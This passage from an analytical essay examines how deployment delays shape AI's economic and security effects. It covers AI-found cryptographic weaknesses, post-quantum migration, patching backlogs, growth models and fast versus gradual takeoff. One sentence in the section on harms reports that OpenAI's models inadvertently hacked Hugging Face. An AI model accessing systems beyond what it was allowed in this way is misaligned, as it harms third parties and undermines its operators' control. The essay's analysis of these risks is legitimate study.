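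Later versions may do better. A randomized variant of the algorithm already solves 3SUM in about *n*^1.998 steps, though a list would need around 10^150 numbers for that to halve the running time. But a lower exponent doesn't guarantee a useful program. Mathematicians have reduced the exponent for multiplying matrices from 3 to below 2.38 since the 1960s, yet the methods with the lowest exponents have so much overhead that nobody uses them.

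### What changes for linear programming

Linear programming is a way of finding the best plan when costs and limits rise in proportion to quantities. Airlines use it to assign crews, and refineries use it to decide which oils to blend. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for it that was found by AI. Strongly polynomial means that the algorithm is efficient and that its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimization, counts finding such an algorithm among the field's two big open problems.

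The immediate effect on the solvers that companies use today is probably small. These solvers normally store numbers to about 16 digits, so the number of digits rarely slows them down. Most rely on the simplex method, which dates from 1947, and on interior-point methods, which developed from work in the 1980s. Mathematicians have constructed problems on which the simplex method takes extremely long, but it is usually fast on the problems that businesses want to solve.

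Earlier breakthroughs in linear programming had very different practical effects. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, and the New York Times reported the result on its front page. In practice the method was much slower than simplex, and solver developers never adopted it. Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method that also runs in polynomial time and led to much faster software.

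Developers can test which precedent the new algorithm follows by running it on public collections of real problems. If it is faster, they can include it in their next release, and an airline would benefit without changing its planning model. Robert Bixby, who helped write several leading solvers, estimated that better algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, and that better computers added a further factor of 1,600. AI that searches directly for speed on real problems might therefore matter more to businesses than AI that settles famous questions about worst-case performance.

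### HAWK and the advantage of being unused

HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or program comes from the person or company named as its source. Its designers had submitted it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is choosing methods that quantum computers shouldn't be able to break. After 18 months of evaluation, HAWK was one of nine candidates to reach the third round in May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

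Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Doubling the key length would have restored HAWK's strength, but short keys were much of its appeal. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its publication, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026).

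The designers had known about the attack since June, so they had more than 17 hours to think it over. Withdrawing HAWK was also easy because nobody had deployed it, so no software had to change, and because NIST still had eight other candidates.

Checking an AI's result isn't always this quick. Researchers could run the attack on HAWK and see it work. The same project produced an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, but that attack was impractical to run. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct.

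### Replacing cryptography that is already in use

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had told the US government first and withheld their methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Britain's cybersecurity agency had already confirmed a new discovery and also saw "no immediate threat".

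People were lucky that replacements already existed. NIST was worried about quantum computers, so it began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Without that work, the world would now have to choose new algorithms as well as install them. AI might speed up the choice, since it can test a candidate in days against ideas that human reviewers might take years to try. Installing the algorithms is a much larger job, and the official American dates show how long the government expects it to take.

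| Systems | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| National security systems | New purchases use post-quantum methods | From January 1, 2027 |
| Important federal civilian systems | Post-quantum methods for agreeing on secret keys | End of 2030 |
| Federal contractors covered by a planned rule | Compliance with NIST's standards | End of 2030 |
| Important federal civilian systems | Post-quantum digital signatures | End of 2031 |

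The first date comes from Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, and the others from the White House's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. Even these dates are part of a faster schedule than the one in 2022, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for national security systems, was aiming for full use by 2035, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that, according to the agency, new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all of those systems.

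The new algorithms are software that anyone can download, but most organisations don't know everywhere they use the old ones. Cryptography is built into websites, door locks, payment terminals, backup tapes and programs whose authors left years ago, so in its December 2 advisory the NSA tells organisations to start with an inventory. Both ends of a connection also have to support the new method, so a bank that upgrades its servers has to keep the old method running until its customers and suppliers have upgraded too. Some equipment can't be updated and has to be replaced, which causes further delays. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, this may include some equipment that people are buying today.

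Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are young companies with recent software and plenty of engineers. A water company with 20-year-old control equipment and two IT staff would find that date much harder to meet.

The switch to post-quantum cryptography has gone quickly where a few companies control the software. Cloudflare, an internet company, reported that by late October 2025 most of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. Browser makers and large hosting companies had turned these methods on, and most users never noticed. Systems without such a central owner change slowly. In 2005, researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that a file hasn't changed, but major browsers kept accepting website certificates that relied on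 it until 2017.

Delay is especially costly with secrets, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses this with a simple condition. If *x* is how long the information must stay secret, *y* is how long the switch will take and *z* is how long it will be before someone can break the old method, some secrets will leak when

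*x* + *y* > *z*

If a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs five years to switch, records it sends just before finishing the switch are safe only if the old method stays unbroken for the next 25 years. Switching later protects new messages but not those that somebody has already recorded. This is a good reason to replace key-agreement methods before signature methods, as the executive order requires, because a forger can't use a future attack on signatures to fool a computer today.

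The new standards may not last either. Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic left the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of them over the long run, though the company found no practical way to break them. If AI finds a serious weakness every few years and each replacement takes ten years, organisations will always be behind. Security experts therefore advise them to make their algorithms quick to replace. AI could help by finding and rewriting cryptography in old code, but the owners would still have to test and install the results.

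### Finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere

The same imbalance affects ordinary software bugs, which are far more common than flaws in the mathematics of encryption. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

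That gave the selected organisations about two months before the public release, and many organisations need longer than that to install a fix. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* studied known flaws that attackers were already using. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them after a patch became available, and 8 percent were still unfixed after a year. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for such flaws within five days of their publication.

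The WannaCry attack shows what can happen between the release of a software fix and its installation. Microsoft released a fix for the underlying flaw in March 2017. In May, 59 days later, WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. The hospitals could have protected themselves without any new discovery, but they needed to install the update on machines that doctors were using, some of which ran old software or controlled medical equipment.

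Defenders also have to fix almost everything, while an attacker may need only one opening. If a hospital has 300 computers and each has a 99 percent chance of having the latest fix, the chance that all of them have it is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. (One unpatched computer doesn't have to mean disaster, since a well-run network can keep an intruder from getting any further.)

| Step | Fixing a flaw | Exploiting it |
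|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Hours or days with AI | Hours or days with AI |
| Testing | The fix must not break anything else | One success may be enough |
| Permission | Managers, customers and sometimes regulators | None |
| Installation | On every affected machine | The victims have already installed the flawed software |

Software can spread very fast when customers install it without testing, but many insist on testing first because a faulty update can do widespread damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

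AI is adding to the pressure to upgrade quickly, because organisations are racing to patch flaws that it has found, and this patching can itself cause failures. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI had found, so upgrading quickly is risky even for an agency that urges others to do it.

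If AI finds flaws faster than people can check and fix them, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows, as it did in the imaginary economy that could deploy only two discoveries a year. Anthropic says this is already happening with software bugs. Defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first, but attackers can still exploit the ones left for later.

In August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter also says that AI is giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Software companies can use AI to find flaws before they release a program, when flaws take little work to fix and nobody has to install a patch. This could favour defenders in the long run, but for some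 years hospitals and factories will still run software written before such tools existed.

Releasing a model in stages gives defenders some extra time. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI planned to limit its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). But the extra time only helps organisations that use it to install fixes, and it ends when somebody else builds a similar model without the restrictions.

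### Why harm can arrive before the benefits

Criminals can use AI without making it reliable, persuading customers to buy it or satisfying a regulator, as companies selling AI products often must. Nobody would buy an AI accountant that failed 99 percent of the time, but if AI makes each attempt at fraud nearly free, a criminal with the same failure rate can try it on 100,000 people and defraud 1,000 of them.

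An average deployment lag can therefore be misleading. Suppose a new AI ability has 99 beneficial uses that each take eight years to reach people and one harmful use that takes a week. The average lag is just over 7.9 years, but the first harm occurs after a week. People planning defences should look at the shortest lag among the dangerous uses.

Harm can also happen without anyone intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

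Many harmful uses face some of the delays that slow useful ones. An army that wants AI-designed drones has to test and manufacture them, and a terrorist who wants a new weapon has to obtain materials and get it to work, often with less money and fewer skilled people than a legitimate company. They can ignore safety rules and accept a high failure rate, but manufacturing and laboratory experiments still take time. Harms such as fraud and hacking have the shortest delays because they need only the computers and phones that attackers and victims already own.

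## What slow deployment does to economic growth

An economy is always deploying thousands of discoveries, each at a different stage, and growth reflects their combined effect. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since 1870, and electricity, antibiotics and computers didn't change that long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the country may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent.

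Forecasts of how AI will affect economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of more than 30 percent a year. Some forecasters expect much more capable AI than others do. They also disagree about how much the parts of the economy that AI improves slowly, or not at all, will hold back the rest.

### Cost disease and weak links

A Beethoven string quartet takes four people about as long to play as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay has still risen, because otherwise they would have left for better-paid work. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, which take far less labour to make than they used to. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. When some sectors become more productive and their products get cheaper, people often spend a growing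 share of their money on the sectors that improve slowly.

The slow sectors also limit total output. Suppose an economy has two sectors, and AI can improve only the one that accounts for 20 percent of spending. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily people replace one product with the other. Here it is 1/2, so when one product becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, people buy only about half a percent more of it relative to the other. If *a* is the output of the AI sector and *b* the output of the slow sector, both compared with today, then

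total output = 1 / (0.2/*a* + 0.8/*b*)

Today *a*, *b* and the total all equal 1. If AI makes its sector ten times as productive, total output rises to 1.22. A further tenfold improvement raises it only to just under 1.25, which is the limit even with infinite productivity (1/0.8). The first tenfold improvement cuts the AI sector's share of spending from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, so later improvements affect very little of the economy.

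Economists call the slow sector a "weak link". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. (Jones is a Stanford economist, not the Benjamin Jones who built the model of research described earlier.) Under the formula, infinite productivity in a sector with 2 percent of spending adds only 2 percent to output, but an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of that sector's output would cut total output by 15 percent.

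The ceiling of 1.25 assumes that workers and machines stay in their present sectors. Once the AI sector needs none of them, they can move to the slow sector, which then has 1.25 times as many as before. If they are just as productive there, total output rises to 1.25/0.8, or 1.56.

The ceiling rises much further as AI covers more of the economy. If AI makes a share *s* of spending infinitely productive and other inputs stay put, the general formula is

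ceiling = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of spending AI covers | σ = 0.3, inputs stay | σ = 0.5, inputs stay | σ = 0.5, inputs move | σ = 0.75, inputs stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

These figures are for the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long the economy takes to reach that level. If output rises by 56 percent over 25 years, AI adds about 1.8 percent a year. If the same rise takes five years, AI adds 9.3 percent a year, which is close to China's growth at its fastest.

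### The case for modest growth

Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, though he calls this very much a guess. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that much of the American economy already consists of inefficient sectors that depend on government. He expects these sectors to adopt AI slowly and to take up a growing share of the economy as AI makes everything else cheaper. He also thinks people will become the bottleneck wherever they work with AI. For example, if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of approval would still limit the number of new medicines.

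An extra half a percentage point of growth a year, which is Cowen's estimate, would make people about 16 percent richer after 30 years than they would otherwise have been. Cowen says the world would be "very different" by then, which seems to overstate a gain of that size. His argument that people are bottlenecks is strong for hospitals and government offices, where laws often require a person, but weaker for firms that can hand the whole job to AI.

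Eli Dourado, an economist who works on technology policy, made a more specific version of the argument in 2023. He argued that policy holds back four large sectors (housing, energy, transport and health) more than technology does. Land-use rules limit housing, for example, and regulation slows energy projects. In health, he cited a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. He expected AI to transform the media, but that sector makes up only about 2 percent of world output. As a teenager he wrongly decided that online video would never work, but he says he would have been right to predict that it would do little for economic growth.

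The SunZia power line took 17 years of permits and planning, which supports Dourado's argument. But policies differ between countries and can change, so SunZia is better evidence about the next decade in the United States than about how much AI can eventually do.

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. He used a simple approximation:

productivity gain ≈ share of output from tasks AI takes over × average cost saving

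Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for tasks worth about 4.6 percent of output, and that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth each year, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

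Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because it assumes that AI affects so few tasks. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that such low estimates consider only models from around 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. If AI took over tasks worth 40 percent of output and halved their cost, Acemoglu's approximation would give a gain of 20 percent.

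Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate small gains in output even from much more capable AI, because they assume that weak links strongly limit output, with σ at 0.3. In their model, AI that is infinitely productive in all cognitive work, which they value at a third of output, raises total output by a little under 20 percent. This assumes that the office workers AI replaces do no other work. If those workers could do the remaining human jobs equally well, the same equations would give a gain of 48 percent. Jones is more pessimistic in a later essay. According to Conversable Economist, he calculates a gain of 19 percent when AI replaces half of all economic inputs, which implies a σ of only about 0.2.

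Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation speeding up research as well as production. In their March 2026 draft, if machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the simulation shows that weak links alone don't rule out explosive growth.

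The slow version depends on shaky historical estimates. The two economists asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call heroic. Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If ChatGPT's automation rates are twice the true ones, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

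### The case for explosive growth

Economists usually define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. The argument for it is that a richer economy can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more workers, and AI that can do people's jobs would remove this limit. The economy could then spend part of its output on chips, run more AI workers on them, and use the extra output to buy more chips.

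Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, described earlier, includes this loop. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, AI workers do them alongside people. Their combined work and physical capital produce output, but the tasks AI can't yet do limit how much the other tasks can add to it. Some of the output then pays for more chips and research.

The main friction in Davidson's model is a limit on how quickly spending on AI can rise. With a tighter limit, AI takes longer to go from doing some tasks to doing all of them. But the model has no deployment lag. Adding a five-year lag to every task would delay the growth in output by about five years.

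Such a delay would slow AI itself less than one might expect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single AI company can pay for more chips from its own revenue, and can grow very fast while total output barely changes. A long delay would still matter once AI companies needed a large share of world output to keep growing. The paper also models how AI speeds up AI research. Its rough calculation suggests that this feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

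Epoch AI's model, GATE, is similar to Davidson's, but an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that people's consumption over time is worth as much as possible. With the default settings in the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), output is

output = *A* × *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

*T* is the work that people and AI do across all tasks, *K* is physical capital, and *A* is the level of other technology, which stays constant. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6. Users can add a fixed factor such as land, but the default leaves it out. At the strongest setting for that factor, doubling both *T* and *K* would raise output by only 62 percent.

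Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in GATE passes 20 percent a year when AI can do just 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent. Weak links can limit the total gain and still allow several years of growth this fast. With GATE's σ, unlimited AI labour in 30 percent of tasks can multiply output by at most about 2.5, even after people have moved to the other tasks and capital has caught up. An economy growing by 20 percent a year takes five years to grow that much.

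GATE does include a cost for building things quickly. Adding a fraction *x* to the stock of physical capital within a year costs

*x* + *cx*²/2

where *c* is one year by default and two years at the top of the suggested range. Doubling the stock in a year costs 1.5 times the normal price by default, and twice the normal price at the top of the range. If an economy spends the equivalent of 30 percent of its capital stock on new capital, the stock grows by 26 percent before wear and tear at the default setting and by 24 percent at the highest. Raising this cost within the suggested range therefore slows construction only slightly. (Chips have a separate and steeper cost.)

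This assumes that enough money can shorten any delay. Money does shorten some delays. For example, xAI brought gas turbines to Memphis on trailers to get power sooner. But money can't shorten a 52-week drug trial, and it can't shorten the queue for electrical transformers until somebody builds another factory.

Potlogea and Ho tried three other frictions, assuming that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt full automation is possible, and that workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation. But none of these frictions is a delay in adoption, and GATE also assumes that AI can do physical work without waiting for robots. GATE is therefore not a good test of whether slow deployment prevents explosive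 growth, though it is a good test of whether weak links do.

Epoch AI says that GATE's results depend on its assumptions and aren't forecasts. Under the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Those settings also imply that the model's planner should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Growth would be higher if GATE let AI improve technologies other than its own hardware and software.

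### Broad automation or faster research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who worked on GATE, argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation, not research. Research is about 3 percent of the economy, while pay for all work is more than half. They also argued that a scientist's job involves much more than reasoning. An AI that could do all of it, including running experiments and working with other people, could do most other jobs too, so broad automation wouldn't depend on AI transforming science first.

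*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to Erdil and Barnett's argument. It models the American economy up to 2030, and even in its most extreme scenario, faster innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent, because new ideas take time to build up and physical tasks still hold back research. But Korinek and his colleagues consider this a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways in which research and automation speed each other up. The four-year horizon also favours Erdil and Barnett's argument, because it leaves out later benefits. A discovery can benefit people for decades, including people who never paid for the research, so research's share of spending understates its value.

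If Erdil and Barnett are right, the slow approval of new medicines limits growth less than the slow reorganisation of ordinary firms does. An insurance company doesn't need a scientific discovery to use AI to handle claims. Robots would also matter more, because broad automation includes physical work such as cooking, cleaning and building.

### Where the forecasts part ways

Korinek and colleagues get widely different forecasts from a single model. In their modest scenario, AI makes American output 1.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. The increase is 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario and 32 percent in the extreme one, in which output is growing by 15 percent a year by then. All three scenarios use the same σ but differ in how much work AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it helps with each task. Even Charles Jones, a co-author known for stressing weak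 links, can get very fast growth by changing those inputs.

| Forecast or model | σ | Work AI takes over | Delay in adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Matters little | About 5% of tasks in ten years | Included in the 5% | Under 2% more output after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, ordinary pace | 0.3 | As fast as since 1950 | Included in the historical pace | 2.5% growth in 2075 |
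| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | 0.3 | Much faster | Included in the historical pace | Nearly 10% growth in 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 0.5 | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | Chosen for the scenario | 15% growth in 2030 |
| *GATE*, default | 0.6 | Eventually all tasks | None | Over 20% growth once AI can do 30% of tasks |

A low σ (strong complementarity between tasks) matters most while essential tasks still need people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that stronger complementarity shifts more of the growth towards the end of automation, when the last bottlenecks disappear. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which data from production lets AI take over more tasks, and growth explodes even though the tasks are strongly complementary.

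Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the real dispute with Jones and Tonetti is about when general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for confused patients at night and rewiring old buildings for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The remaining weak links would then be constraints such as energy. Given the robot forecasts described earlier, 2030 seems too early for robots to outperform people across the whole economy.

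Another objection is that people will work hardest on whatever is holding back the economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, so nobody can aim research at the bottlenecks. This is a real weakness of the model over several decades, but it matters less over a few years. In the memory shortage, for example, chipmakers know what is scarce but can't supply it quickly.

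I think the modest forecasts are more believable for the next few years, mainly because they account for slow adoption. The 2026 surveys of businesses and executives are consistent with those forecasts, but they provide little evidence about the 2030s, when firms may be using AI that needs far less help to fit into their work. Nearly all the difference between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios appears after 2027, so we can't tell from today's output figures which one we are in.

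### What output statistics miss

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, mostly counts things people buy, valued at their prices. If someone pays an adviser $200 to explain a contract, that adds $200 to GDP. If a free AI system explains it equally well, the client is better off, but GDP doesn't include the value of the advice, even if the client spends the $200 on something else. For similar reasons, Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of AI that people use for their own household tasks.

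The missing value can be large. In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published surveys asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various free services. The median answer for a year without search engines was about $17,500. People didn't actually have to give up search engines, so their answers are probably too high, but even a tenth of that sum would be large for a service most people pay nothing to use.

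GDP can miss ordinary business activity too. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that official figures have understated recent American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028, four times the boost to growth that Cowen expects from AI.

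Better health may be the most important benefit that GDP leaves out. Suppose a $1,000 pill cures 100,000 people who would otherwise each need treatment costing $50,000 a year. Health spending falls by $4.9 billion in the first year. The doctors and nurses can treat other patients, and some of those cured will go back to work, which adds to output. But GDP doesn't include the value of the extra years of life. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2003 that longer lives had been worth about as much to Americans over the twentieth century as all the growth in their other consumption.

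GDP can also rise when people are no better off. When a hospital pays engineers to fix software flaws that AI has exposed, the work adds to GDP but at best leaves the hospital as safe as it was before. O'Neill and colleagues warn that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, and GDP doesn't subtract that damage. In the early years of an industrial explosion, output could double several times while most of it went into new robots, mines and factories, and households might have little more to consume than before.

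## What deployment delays imply for gradual and discontinuous takeoff

Someone who watched only output, profits and employment in 2026 could reasonably have concluded that no takeoff was under way, while someone who watched mathematics would have concluded that one was. Both could have good evidence because there is a long delay between discovery and use. People have used this delay to argue both that superhuman AI will arrive gradually and that it will arrive abruptly, but the delay doesn't settle the question.

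### Four combinations of progress and spread

Sarma and colleagues treat how fast AI improves and how fast it spreads as separate disputes. A person can expect very fast progress inside AI companies and still expect the economy to take decades to absorb it. They discuss that combination and its opposite, slow progress that spreads quickly. The table adds the other two combinations.

| AI improves | AI spreads | What people outside the AI companies would observe |
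|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | Jobs, prices and products change within months of each new model |
| Fast | Slowly | Striking results in research, but ordinary figures for output and employment |
| Slowly | Fast | A steady run of modest changes, each soon after the improvement behind it |
| Slowly | Slowly | Small improvements and a gentle rise in use |

The second row fits 2026 best. It is also the combination that worries some people most, because outsiders might learn little about a system until its developer released it. That would happen if a company kept its best systems to itself and published nothing about them. The second row would then look just like the fourth to outsiders, even in statistics about output. Slow deployment alone doesn't hide progress. Anyone could read about the Riemann proof the day after the announcement, although hardly anyone had a use for it.

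### Years of progress per calendar year

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposes a measure closer to the physical world than test scores. In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Her measure is how many years of progress, counted at the average pace of the past 20 years or so, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

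On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Within further months, weeks or days, it produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until machines also do the physical work behind it, such as making chips. People would see physical signs of the change earlier, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. On the third view, there is no takeoff, and automated science makes research modestly faster or merely keeps it from slowing down.

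Cotra notes that even on the fast view, AI's mental abilities would grow rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. Only physical technology would jump, and that is what people outside the AI companies would notice. A gradual takeoff in capabilities can therefore seem discontinuous to nearly everybody.

Laboratory delays limit how many years of progress AI can produce in one calendar year. Suppose battery makers used to find a better cathode every five years, each new cathode builds on the last, and each needs its own 250-day cycling test. Even if AI did the thinking instantly, only about one and a half cathodes could follow one another in a year, which is about seven years of progress at the old rate. To reach a hundred years of progress per calendar year, AI would have to predict the results well enough to skip more than nine tests in ten. That may be possible in a field with good simulations,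 but it is much less plausible for spacecraft.

This measure mostly leaves out the delays that come after a technology works in the laboratory. A working laboratory cathode counts as progress even if no car contains one. The measure is therefore better suited to some questions than others, and military power is one that it suits. As Cotra points out, if a six-month lead in AI gives a country a lead of centuries in weapons technology, that country could probably impose its will on everyone else without selling anything to households.

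### Whether weaker AI arrives in time to matter

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build very powerful AI, which might make the economy grow by 50 percent in a year rather than double. He thought that years probably separate the two, so incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world already changing very fast.

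Deployment delays weaken this argument, even though they slow everything down. A very powerful AI can make the economy grow by 50 percent only if firms use it widely. If two years separate the weaker AI from the stronger one and firms need one year to put the weaker AI to work, people get a year of very fast growth as a warning. If firms need five years, the stronger AI arrives three years before the weaker one has had its full effect.

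Christiano responds that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies can deploy each version before a much better one replaces it. This is plausible for software, but it poorly describes anything that needs a drug trial or a new factory, and those account for many of the changes that would make the world feel transformed.

Deployment delays make takeoff more gradual in one respect. Software reaches people much sooner than medicines or power lines do, so the impact of even a discontinuous jump in capability would be spread out over time. Because these delays would come after the jump, they would give people more time to adapt to the discoveries but no extra time to prepare for the AI.

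### How the growth of deployed AI decides the label

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of deployment. Suppose that people always produce 1 unit of output a year, and that AI systems in actual use produce *A* units, which grow *g* times every year. Total output is 1 + *A*. It doubles over the next year if

1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), so *A* = 1/(*g* − 2)

By Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The table shows how much total output grows in the four years before that one-year doubling.

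| Yearly growth of deployed AI output (*g*) | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Christiano's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 | 2.85 times | Slow |
| 3 times | 1 | 1.98 times | Fast, just barely |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 1.50 times | Fast |
| 10 times | 0.125 | 1.12 times | Fast |

The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is at a *g* just under 3. (If *g* is 2 or less, output never doubles within a year.) Small changes to the assumptions move the line, so its exact position isn't very important. For example, if human output also grows by 3 percent a year, total output at *g* = 3 grows 2.19 times in the four years before the doubling, so the same AI counts as a slow takeoff instead of a fast one. Christiano once put the chance of a fast takeoff by his definition at 30 percent. He later raised it to between 40 and 50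 percent, but nearly all of that was for cases close to the line.

The sum also assumes that people and AI work separately. When AI makes its users more productive, the economy gains more, and sooner, than it would from AI working alone. Christiano thinks even a modest effect of this kind would make takeoff noticeably more gradual. Others expect it to matter little, because the tasks that still need people would hold back the rest.

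In this model, a shortage of deployment capacity changes the label because it lowers *g*, while a fixed lag only postpones growth. Suppose the useful work AI could do quadruples each year, but firms, installers and regulators can only increase its use 2.5-fold each year. Takeoff then moves from the third row of the table to the first.

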